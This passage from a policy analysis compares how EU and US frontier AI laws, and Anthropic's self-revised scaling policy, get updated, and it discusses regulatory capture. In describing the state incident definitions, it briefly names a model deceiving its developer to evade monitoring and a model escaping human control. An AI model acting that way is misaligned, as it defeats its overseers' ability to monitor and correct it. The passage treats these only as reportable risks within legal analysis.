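Only legislators can change the definitions, the list of prohibited practices, the basic duties of providers, the eight areas in Annex III, the maximum fines and the dates on which the rules apply. The Commission can still influence how people interpret a definition. In guidelines issued in July 2025, it said it would generally treat a model as general-purpose if the model was trained using more than 10²³ FLOP and could generate language, images or video. The Commission can revise that figure at any time, but courts would not have to follow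 the guidelines.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A common estimate for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. An invented model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold:

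6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model's provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider could argue that the model posed no systemic risk despite its size, but would have to supply the evidence.

When legislators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, very few models exceeded it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, identified GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first to do so, and had counted more than 30 by June 2025. It reviewed releases from companies with enough hardware to train one, such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, and looked for lesser-known models whose test scores matched those of models already above the threshold. The count is an estimate because many developers do not disclose their training compute.

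*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that the number of models exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP will keep growing, reaching between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. It forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed ten times that threshold by then. Epoch AI concluded that regulators who rely on training compute will have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the threshold is for. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model as capable as GPT-4 no longer qualifies, and a fixed threshold fits the law's purpose less well every year. Raising it would also let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models. But a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon doesn't become less dangerous when newer models are better at it. Developers are also learning to get more out of the same amount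 of compute, so a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP today may be more dangerous than one trained with more in 2023. Article 51(3) lists such improvements as a reason to amend the threshold, and they could justify lowering it or adding other measures of capability.

The Commission planned to review the threshold in 2026 but put off work on the main alternative to it, the criteria for systemic risk. In February 2026 LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note that listed the review among the year's priorities. The first priority was an implementing act on enforcement procedures for general-purpose models. The note gave the criteria low priority, although it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026.

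In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. Legislators amended the Act in July without changing the threshold, and no delegated act appears to have changed it since.

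A single increase would not last long. Suppose the compute used for the largest models grows fourfold a year, close to its average pace in recent years. The time before a tenfold increase is used up would be:

log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years, or about 20 months

The objection period would take three to six of those months. Drafting could take far longer. The Commission needed 25 months for its delegated acts on TPO and titanium dioxide, and compute growing at this rate would increase almost eighteenfold in that time. Changing a compute threshold takes less scientific work than classifying a chemical, so the Commission should be able to act much faster, but the statute sets no deadline.

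In the meantime, the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Like an American order to one company, a designation has to be repeated for each similar case.

### Who wrote the code of practice

The Act describes the duties of frontier developers in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the detail. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, which began in September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on successive drafts. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the statutory deadline but less than ten months after drafting began. By contrast, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and the first standard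 came out 41 months later.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. These providers must each write a safety framework that explains how they test for severe risks and what they do when a risk level is reached, and they must reassess it at least once a year. The chapter repeatedly requires methods that are at least "state of the art". Like the similar clause in medical device law, this requirement can become stricter without an amendment.

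OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, judged the code adequate. Developers can therefore use it to show that they comply, but it does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

The code is due for review at least every two years. Updates apply only to signatories that agree to them, and signatories can withdraw. Frontier AI can change a lot in two years, so much of the adjustment between reviews will probably come through interpretation of the code. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply it.

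The Commission can also publish its own reading of the text. Its October 2026 study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, covers the commitment to define who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist. The study is not binding, but a company that ignores the checklist may find it harder to persuade the AI Office that it complies.

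### What signatories can refuse

Because independent experts led the drafting, developers had less control over the first version of the code than manufacturers often have in standards committees. Campaign groups still objected that model providers had privileged access through their own workshops with the drafters. As in other industries, the drafters needed the companies' knowledge, but the companies had an interest in lighter commitments.

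Industry's position is stronger when the code needs updating. Each signatory can refuse a stricter version, and the largest developers can threaten to leave together. The AI Office may then propose only what these developers are likely to accept, since a demanding code without OpenAI or Google would achieve little. The Taskforce could add to this pressure, because its members are the companies that have to comply. Other interests are represented in the Advisory Forum, but it can only advise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones.

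A developer that left the code would still be bound by the Act. Any company outside the code must show that it meets the same duties by other adequate means, and the Commission can disagree. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Refusing a reasonable update is therefore risky for a company that expects the Commission to enforce the law.

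That depends partly on staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society organisations, joined by two members of Parliament and several researchers, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results. Without such checks, a developer could influence both whether the threshold applies to it and how well it appears to comply. By November 2026 the Commission had requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their practices in response.

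### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission published a proposal to amend the AI Act on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). The law firm Cobalt reports that Parliament and the Council signed the resulting law on 8 July 2026 and that it entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before most duties on high-risk systems would have begun to apply.

Late standards were one of the main reasons for the change. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, the first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also cites delays in setting up national authorities and the lack of common specifications and guidance. Without the change, companies would have had to meet general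 legal requirements with no agreed way to test whether they did.

The law postponed the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had proposed starting the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates in the final law. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which companies can plan for more easily. But another delay in the standards would again require a new law, as delays repeatedly have for medical devices.

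Two other changes had to go through Parliament and the Council. One narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk, to exclude functions such as convenience or performance optimisation that do not affect safety. The other banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed this ban, but legislators could add it quickly because they were already negotiating a suitable law. There will not always be such a law under negotiation when a new danger appears.

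The Digital Omnibus added three delegated powers:

- The Commission must specify by August 2027 where AI Act requirements can be limited because other product laws already protect people equally well. The overall level of protection may not fall.
- It can update a new list of types of AI system, which determines what each notified body may assess.
- It must add AI requirements to the annex of the EU's machinery law that sets safety requirements, and these must apply by August 2028. Here the objection period is two months, which Parliament or the Council can extend by two.

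None of these powers concerns frontier models, and the law removed one that did. The original Act let the Commission approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity throughout the EU, which might have extended the code's influence to companies that had not signed it. The European Parliament and Council considered this unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate. If it finds the code for general-purpose models inadequate, it can still set common rules by implementing act, so signatories who block every improvement could end up with binding rules that they like less.

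Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that the EU mainly gave itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later date does not change. People who support those demands have a different reason for concern, since they will wait up to 16 months longer for the protection. But the procedure was quick, taking eight months from proposal to entry into force, far less than the delay in the standards that made the law necessary.

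### Only the Commission can start a revision

A 2026 academic comparison examined how well eight EU digital laws can adapt to change. The laws date from 2022 to 2024 and include the AI Act, the Digital Services Act for online platforms and the Cyber Resilience Act for connected products. The comparison used 14 criteria in four groups: how regulators monitor a law's effects, what triggers a review, which parts can change and by what procedure, and whether any institution is responsible for learning from experience.

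The AI Act did better than most. The Commission must consider every year whether to amend the list of high-risk uses and the prohibited practices, and must review most other parts every four years. The Act also names topics to examine in a review, such as the state of standards and technological developments. It created the AI Office, the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, which can pass on what they learn. The Act's main weaknesses were in monitoring. Companies do not have to send regulators data continuously, and the law seldom requires machine-readable reports.

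Under all eight laws, only the Commission can formally start a revision. Member states, national agencies and independent authorities can advise it, and the AI Board can recommend changes to the AI Act. The comparison treats this reliance on the Commission as a bottleneck, because a single institution must notice a problem, understand it and find time to act.

In chemicals and medicines law, a single member state can start a review, as Sweden did for TPO and France for titanium dioxide. No government can do the same for the AI Act's compute threshold. The Commission has the staff and the overview to keep the rules consistent, and reviews started by 27 governments could overwhelm a small office. But a company that prefers the current threshold only has to persuade the Commission not to act.

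A deadline would make it harder for the Commission not to act. In 2015, in a case brought by Sweden, the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by missing the statutory deadline for adopting delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. Article 51(3) instead requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", so a government that sued over a delay would first have to prove that an amendment was necessary.

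### The case against frequent change

Developers plan large training runs many months ahead and sign contracts for chips and electricity even earlier. If the Commission lowered the threshold during a run, a company could face safety duties it had not budgeted for. Raising the threshold could be unfair to companies that had already paid to comply. Repeated changes would hurt small firms most because few have lawyers to follow them. Each revision also gives industry another chance to lobby, and large developers can afford to do so every time.

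The EU's courts recognise legal certainty as a general principle. The Court of Justice has often said that rules must enable people "to know precisely the extent of the obligations imposed on them". A code that constantly followed the latest research might fail that test, and so might a duty to use "state of the art" methods if nobody specified what they were.

The 2026 comparison accepts that constant change could discourage investment, but argues that legal certainty does not require fixed rules. Companies can plan for a change if they know when reviews take place, what evidence the regulator will consider and how long they will have to adapt. An outdated rule also creates uncertainty, because nobody knows how strictly the regulator will enforce it or when it will change.

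Developers know that the Commission put the compute threshold under review in 2026, but not whether it will rise, fall or stay the same, or when they will find out. Either a decision to keep it at 10²⁵ FLOP until a stated date or a decision to raise it with six months' notice would give them more certainty.

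## United States frontier AI laws: rules that developers write and revise themselves

Three American states require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, whereas signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York finished rewriting its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. Under these laws, each developer decides how dangerous a model must be before precautions apply and what those precautions are. The developer can revise these rules without anyone's approval, but the state can penalise it for breaking them.

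### What the statutes fix

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, uses the same figures. The Illinois General Assembly's law has the same revenue threshold and the same definition of the underlying general-purpose model.

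A framework must explain how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents that involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control. The framework must also cover the use of outside evaluators, protection against theft and the criteria for updating the framework.

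SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). A developer could therefore set its danger threshold too high and still comply, as long as it described the threshold honestly and kept to it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
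| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

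The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the Illinois law's reporting deadlines, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives its start dates. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) instead emphasizes New York's shorter reporting deadline and treats the state's law as another separate standard.

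California and New York define incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, would itself count only if it led to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without causing harm, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. European medicines regulators, by contrast, accept reports of any suspected side effect. The states will therefore learn about fewer near misses, even though these could show that a framework needs changing.

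### What happens when a framework changes

In California and New York, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define this term, so the developer has some room to decide which changes to explain.

A developer has 30 days after changing its rules to justify the change, so it could relax a safeguard and explain why four weeks later, when the model was already in use. No official can reject the justification as inadequate. The FDA, by contrast, approves a device maker's change control plan in advance.

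The penalties can also discourage developers from making ambitious commitments. A developer that promises monthly tests breaks the law if it misses one, so promising tests "as appropriate" carries less legal risk. The statutes prohibit false or misleading statements, but not vague ones. New York tries to limit this by requiring frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, though its regulator will have to decide how much detail is enough.

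From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. Latham & Watkins describes this duty in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) as having "no analog in California or New York law". The law includes rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An audit could expose a company that ignores its own framework, but a compliance auditor may have little to say about a weak framework that the company follows perfectly.

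### Who can update the definitions

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have given officials more power to keep the rules current by creating a state board that could update by regulation which models the law covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". An expert group that Newsom then convened recommended ways to change both the thresholds and the measures used to decide which models to cover.

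Early versions of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed this power, along with a requirement for independent audits from 2030, to address opponents' concerns. After that, only the legislature could change the definition. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The opponents named in the committee's analysis were business groups, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill.

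The state's Department of Technology now advises the legislature instead. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, it must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. It can recommend criteria based on what models can do as well as compute. On its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department invited anyone to submit suggestions before 1 June 2026.

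These recommendations have no legal effect until legislators pass a bill and the governor signs it. Ordinary California bills normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a recommendation delivered at the end of 2026 would probably not change the law before January 2028. If the largest training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, they will have quadrupled by then. California's advantage over the EU is that its department must report by a fixed date, although nobody has to act on the report.

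New York gave its regulator more power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended law brought the duties closer to California's and authorised an office in the Department of Financial Services to issue regulations. These can implement the act and may add reporting or publication requirements, such as what developers must disclose after an incident. The office could therefore demand more information without a new law. However, the compute threshold is set in the statute, and the office can only recommend changes to the act itself, in yearly reports from 2028.

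Large developers will pay the New York office's costs, much as drug companies help pay the FDA's. By November 2026, the office had opened registration and the Attorney General had announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Seven revisions in fifteen months

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntarily in 2023 and revised it seven times between March 2025 and July 2026. Five of these revisions clearly tightened or loosened a commitment, as the detailed change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows.

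| Version and date | What became stricter | What became looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | A new threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | – | The main security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Regular risk reports and published safety goals | No unconditional promise to keep risk acceptable or stop |
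| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | – |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted a public risk report | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

The trust's members may not directly hold shares in Anthropic. The company's board must consult the trust before approving a change to the policy.

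The May 2025 change concerned ASL-3, a set of safeguards for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued that misuse was more likely to come from users who bypassed a model's restrictions than from stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. Eight days after the change, it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The argument may be sound, but a company is poorly placed to judge whether a security standard is too strict just before it has to meet that standard.

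Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) made the largest change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to doing alone. In return, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as public but "not hard commitments".

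Versions 3.1 and 3.3 mainly redefined thresholds. In February 2026 the policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to Anthropic's revision log (2026), readers found this unclear because it could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the pace of progress and published the correction in just over five weeks. In July it settled another question by choosing the narrower reading, under which a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep overall progress steady. Crossing the threshold can make an outside review of Anthropic's risk report compulsory.

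Anthropic published these changes, in version 3.0 of its policy, on the day they took effect, which is the latest the policy allows. This is earlier than SB 53 requires, but the law's deadline may not apply to the policy, because Anthropic says it handles the law's requirements in "separate compliance frameworks". A developer can therefore make its most ambitious promises in a voluntary document and promise less in the one that California can enforce. It would still break the law if it made materially false statements in either document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

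### The case for letting developers revise

Tests for dangerous abilities change quickly, and developers are usually the first to see when one has stopped working. When Anthropic dropped some detailed testing rules in October 2024, it said fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified. It later found lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future models. The April 2026 correction supports letting developers revise their own rules, since a legislature would hardly have fixed an ambiguous definition within weeks. If every change needed approval, developers might also keep using a poor test because it was already approved.

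Developers that revise their own rules can also make them easier to meet. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that frequent deadlines left too little time for better tests. Anthropic did not need an independent regulator's approval for this change, though a regulator might have agreed to it.

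Flexibility also conflicts with one of the original purposes of these policies. One of their designers recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they were meant to create "forcing functions". If a company's policy says the company cannot safely train a model without certain protections, the company has a strong reason to develop them in time. That reason becomes much weaker if the company can remove the condition when the protections are late. Anthropic says in its current policy that it will try not to lower its goals simply because it cannot achieve them, but the company itself decides whether it has lowered them for that reason.

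### When competitors relax together

Anthropic justifies its less absolute commitments by pointing to competition. It argues that a unilateral pause could leave the world less safe, because if one developer stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models.

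Some of the policy's promises therefore depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

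Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and its board and trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. But if every developer adopted the same conditions and distrusted at least one of the others, none would have to delay, even if all would have accepted stricter rules that applied to everyone. The state laws would not prevent this, because each developer could publish an honest justification that cited the others.

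The laws could still make cooperation easier. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell whether its conditions apply. Compulsory frameworks, and the risk assessment summaries that large developers must publish when they release a model, give competitors better evidence of one another's precautions. That evidence could also encourage a company to copy a competitor's weaker safeguards, so disclosure helps most when every company must meet a minimum standard. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties judged the safety arguments of all relevant developers.

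### The White House accord

The federal government has begun to arrange such a minimum without a new law. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of all kinds. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

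The auditors should thus be in place a year before Illinois requires them, but a month before the new standards are due. Until those standards are ready, the auditors will have to rely largely on existing ones and each company's own rules. Because the companies hire the auditors, the auditors have the same reason to be lenient as Europe's notified bodies.

The standards' strictness will depend largely on who writes them. If the companies draft them together, they may agree only to what they all already do. Government officials could ask for more, but under a voluntary accord they would need the companies' continued consent. In either case, the administration and the companies could strengthen or weaken the standards within weeks, because no statute requires a public draft or a comment period for a voluntary commitment. To bind a company that refused to take part, an agency would need the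 legal authority to do so and would normally have to follow the federal rulemaking procedure.

State law could also give the accord's standards some force. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the accord's standards came to count as either, these developers would have to address them. A developer that adopted the standards in its framework could be penalized for breaking them, and developers could add revised standards at the next yearly review. But both statutes require only an explanation, so a developer could explain why it had chosen to do less.

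## Speed, capture and evidence compared across the cases

| Procedure | Who starts a change | Proof needed | Who decides | Legal deadline | Actual time | The product meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH listing (Annex XIV) | A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request | The substance is of very high concern | The Commission, after a committee vote and veto period | None for the Commission's draft | Chromium trioxide: 6 years 9 months from candidate list to sunset date | Stays in use, even past the sunset date if a company applied in time |
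| REACH restriction (Annex XVII) | A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request | An unacceptable risk that needs EU-wide action | The Commission, after a committee vote and veto period | 3 months for the Commission's draft | About 5 years for each PFAS restriction | Stays in use |
| Titanium dioxide classification | A member state or a company | Suspected hazard, such as tumours in one species | The Commission, by delegated act | 18 months for RAC; no fixed limit for the Commission | 5 years 4 months from proposal to labels | Sold without the warning |
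| European medicines | EMA or a national agency | A signal to start; PRAC's scientific judgement to act | National agencies or the Commission, on PRAC's advice | 105 days to a draft decision in the urgent procedure | 1 month for the AstraZeneca vaccine | Usually stays on sale; authorities can suspend it at once |
| US medicines | FDA or the company | Reasonable evidence of a causal link | FDA | About 90 days from FDA's notice, which FDA can extend | Median of 11 years from approval to label change | Sold with the old label |
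| European devices (standards) | The Commission, by a request to standards bodies | Agreement among the drafters, then a Commission review | The Commission, by listing the standard | Set in each request | 29 months to list the new ISO 14971 | Stays on sale while its certificate is valid |
| US devices (change control plans) | The manufacturer | The pass marks in the plan | FDA for the plan, the manufacturer for each update | None | As soon as an update passes, if the company makes one | The old version stays in use |
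| EU AI Act (compute threshold) | The Commission | A change is necessary to reflect the state of the art | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | None for starting; 3 to 6 months for objections | No change so far | Models stay available; the Commission can designate one individually |
| US state AI laws (frameworks) | The developer | None, only a published justification | The developer | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a change | Seven revisions of Anthropic's voluntary policy in 15 months | Models stay in use |

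The times start at different points, so they can't be used to rank the procedures by speed. For example, the time for American medicines starts at approval, while the time for titanium dioxide starts at a formal proposal.

### Four explanations of speed

Decisions about one product should be faster than decisions about a class, because officials have fewer uses to examine and fewer companies to answer. EMA assessed one vaccine in a month, while SEAC spent years on PFAS. REACH authorisations, which follow a listing, fit this explanation worst. Each covers only named applicants and stated uses, but drafting one took about 50% longer than drafting a restriction that applied to everyone, according to figures the Commission gave the European Ombudsman. The Commission had over seven times as many applications as restrictions to decide, and deciding product by product saves time only when there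 are few products.

A second explanation is that deadlines work only when missing them has a consequence. The Commission usually misses its three-month limit under REACH, and nobody penalises it. A drug company that ignores an FDA label order can lose the right to ship its product. European medical devices do not fit this explanation, however. Many manufacturers were on course to miss the certificate deadline even though this would have shut them out of the EU market, and legislators postponed it to prevent shortages. A penalty that also harms patients is hard to impose, and companies can anticipate this.

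Some deadlines also work without a penalty for missing them. RAC met its 18-month limit for both TPO and titanium dioxide. The Commission, which had no fixed limit, then took longer both times. A deadline probably helps most when one body has a defined task, although SEAC had such a task for PFAS and still finished years late.

It also matters who loses while a decision is pending. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB) examined 1,109 chemical dossiers and found that EU law presses authorities to let a chemical onto the market within three weeks, but officials then need about a decade to gather the data and build a case for controlling it. Meanwhile, the manufacturer keeps selling the chemical and other people bear the risk. The EEB and ClientEarth later estimated that restrictions delayed beyond the legal deadline had led to 98,000 tonnes of pollution, according to e-mc2.gr's *Largest-ever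 ban on toxic chemicals in EU hit by ‘extremely frustrating’ delays*. Most of it was lead from ammunition and fishing tackle, for which the delay was 23 months. When manufacturers stood to lose from delay, as they did when medical device certificates were expiring, legislators quickly passed repeated extensions.

European medicines fit this explanation worst. A company can keep selling a medicine without a new warning until the authorities act, so it loses little by delay, yet PRAC often acts within months. Public officials control the timetable, and delay can hurt the regulator as well as whichever side the default disadvantages. A French court, for example, fined the national medicines regulator over Mediator.

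The last explanation is that officials can act on weaker evidence if a measure is temporary, as EMA did with its age limit on the chikungunya vaccine. American label changes fit this explanation poorly, because FDA accepts fairly weak evidence for warnings that have no end date. Regulators can also be slow to reverse a measure even when they have the power to, as FDA was with the boxed warning on Chantix.

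Of the four factors, the default explains the most cases. It helps explain why REACH applicants tolerate delay and why device makers got extensions so quickly. But the procedures also differ in how easily anyone can see the harm, and there are too few cases to separate the effect of that difference from the effects of the other factors.

### What counts as capture

Companies that gain from delay have a motive to cause it, but that does not prove that they did. The economist George Stigler, the best-known source of the idea that industries control their regulators, argued in a 1971 article that an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can prohibit, compel, tax and subsidise, so companies have good reason to seek its help, for example in keeping competitors out. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan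 and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

Stigler proposed identifying a rule's real purpose by looking at who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find some. They discuss an American limit on cotton dust that large firms stopped opposing once they complied with it. One economist took this as a sign that the firms valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Inertia or broad public support could explain the rule's survival equally well.

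They are just as sceptical of a famous 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new railway regulator. Olney expected the regulator to satisfy the public while supervising the railroads in name only. The letter records only the prediction of one observer with a stake in the outcome, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

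For Carpenter and Moss, capture means that regulation consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A researcher has to do the following:

- set out an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry
- show that the industry sought this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of the move

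They also distinguish weak capture, where a rule still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. They think weak capture is fairly common. The usual remedy for a weakly captured agency is to keep it and reduce the influence on it.

The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture exceptionally demanding, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss name only one American agency, the former airline regulator, where capture comes close to being fully proven, and they have doubts even about that case. They accept that such a strict standard will miss some real capture, but they consider careless accusations the more common mistake.

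None of the cases in the table meets the standard for capture. California's SB 53 may come closest, because it is on record that business groups objected and that legislators decided to remove the Attorney General's updating power in response. To call this capture, a critic would still have to show that the public would have been better off if the Attorney General had kept the power.

### Influence through information

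Companies can also gain influence by giving a regulator too much information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that American administrative law puts no limit on how much participants submit. Rules meant to make decisions transparent encourage them to send as much as possible, until hardly anyone else can follow the file. An agency that fears a lawsuit won't risk ignoring any of it. The titanium dioxide judgment, which was decided on a single unaddressed factor, gives European companies a similar incentive.

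Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. Before EPA published a proposal, its files recorded an average of 84 informal contacts with industry per rule, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. These contacts outnumbered the later formal comments by more than two to one. EPA weakened rules more often when industry sent more formal comments.

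EPA has a reputation for resisting gifts, job offers and cosy relationships, so Wagner and colleagues think the imbalance comes from the procedure. Part of it comes from the statute, which required EPA to base its limits on what the cleanest plants in each industry already achieved, and EPA could hardly learn that without talking to the plants. The count also measures access, and an official can take eighty calls from an industry without giving it what it wants.

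More recently, Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied changes to the text of rules. They split EPA proposals into individual obligations, such as a limit or a reporting duty, and used AI to match them with public comments. EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters addressed and 51.5% of the others. But when obligations in the same rulemaking were compared, the difference was too uncertain to attribute to the comments. Most revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on, and EPA revised obligations about as often when commenters supported them as when they opposed them.

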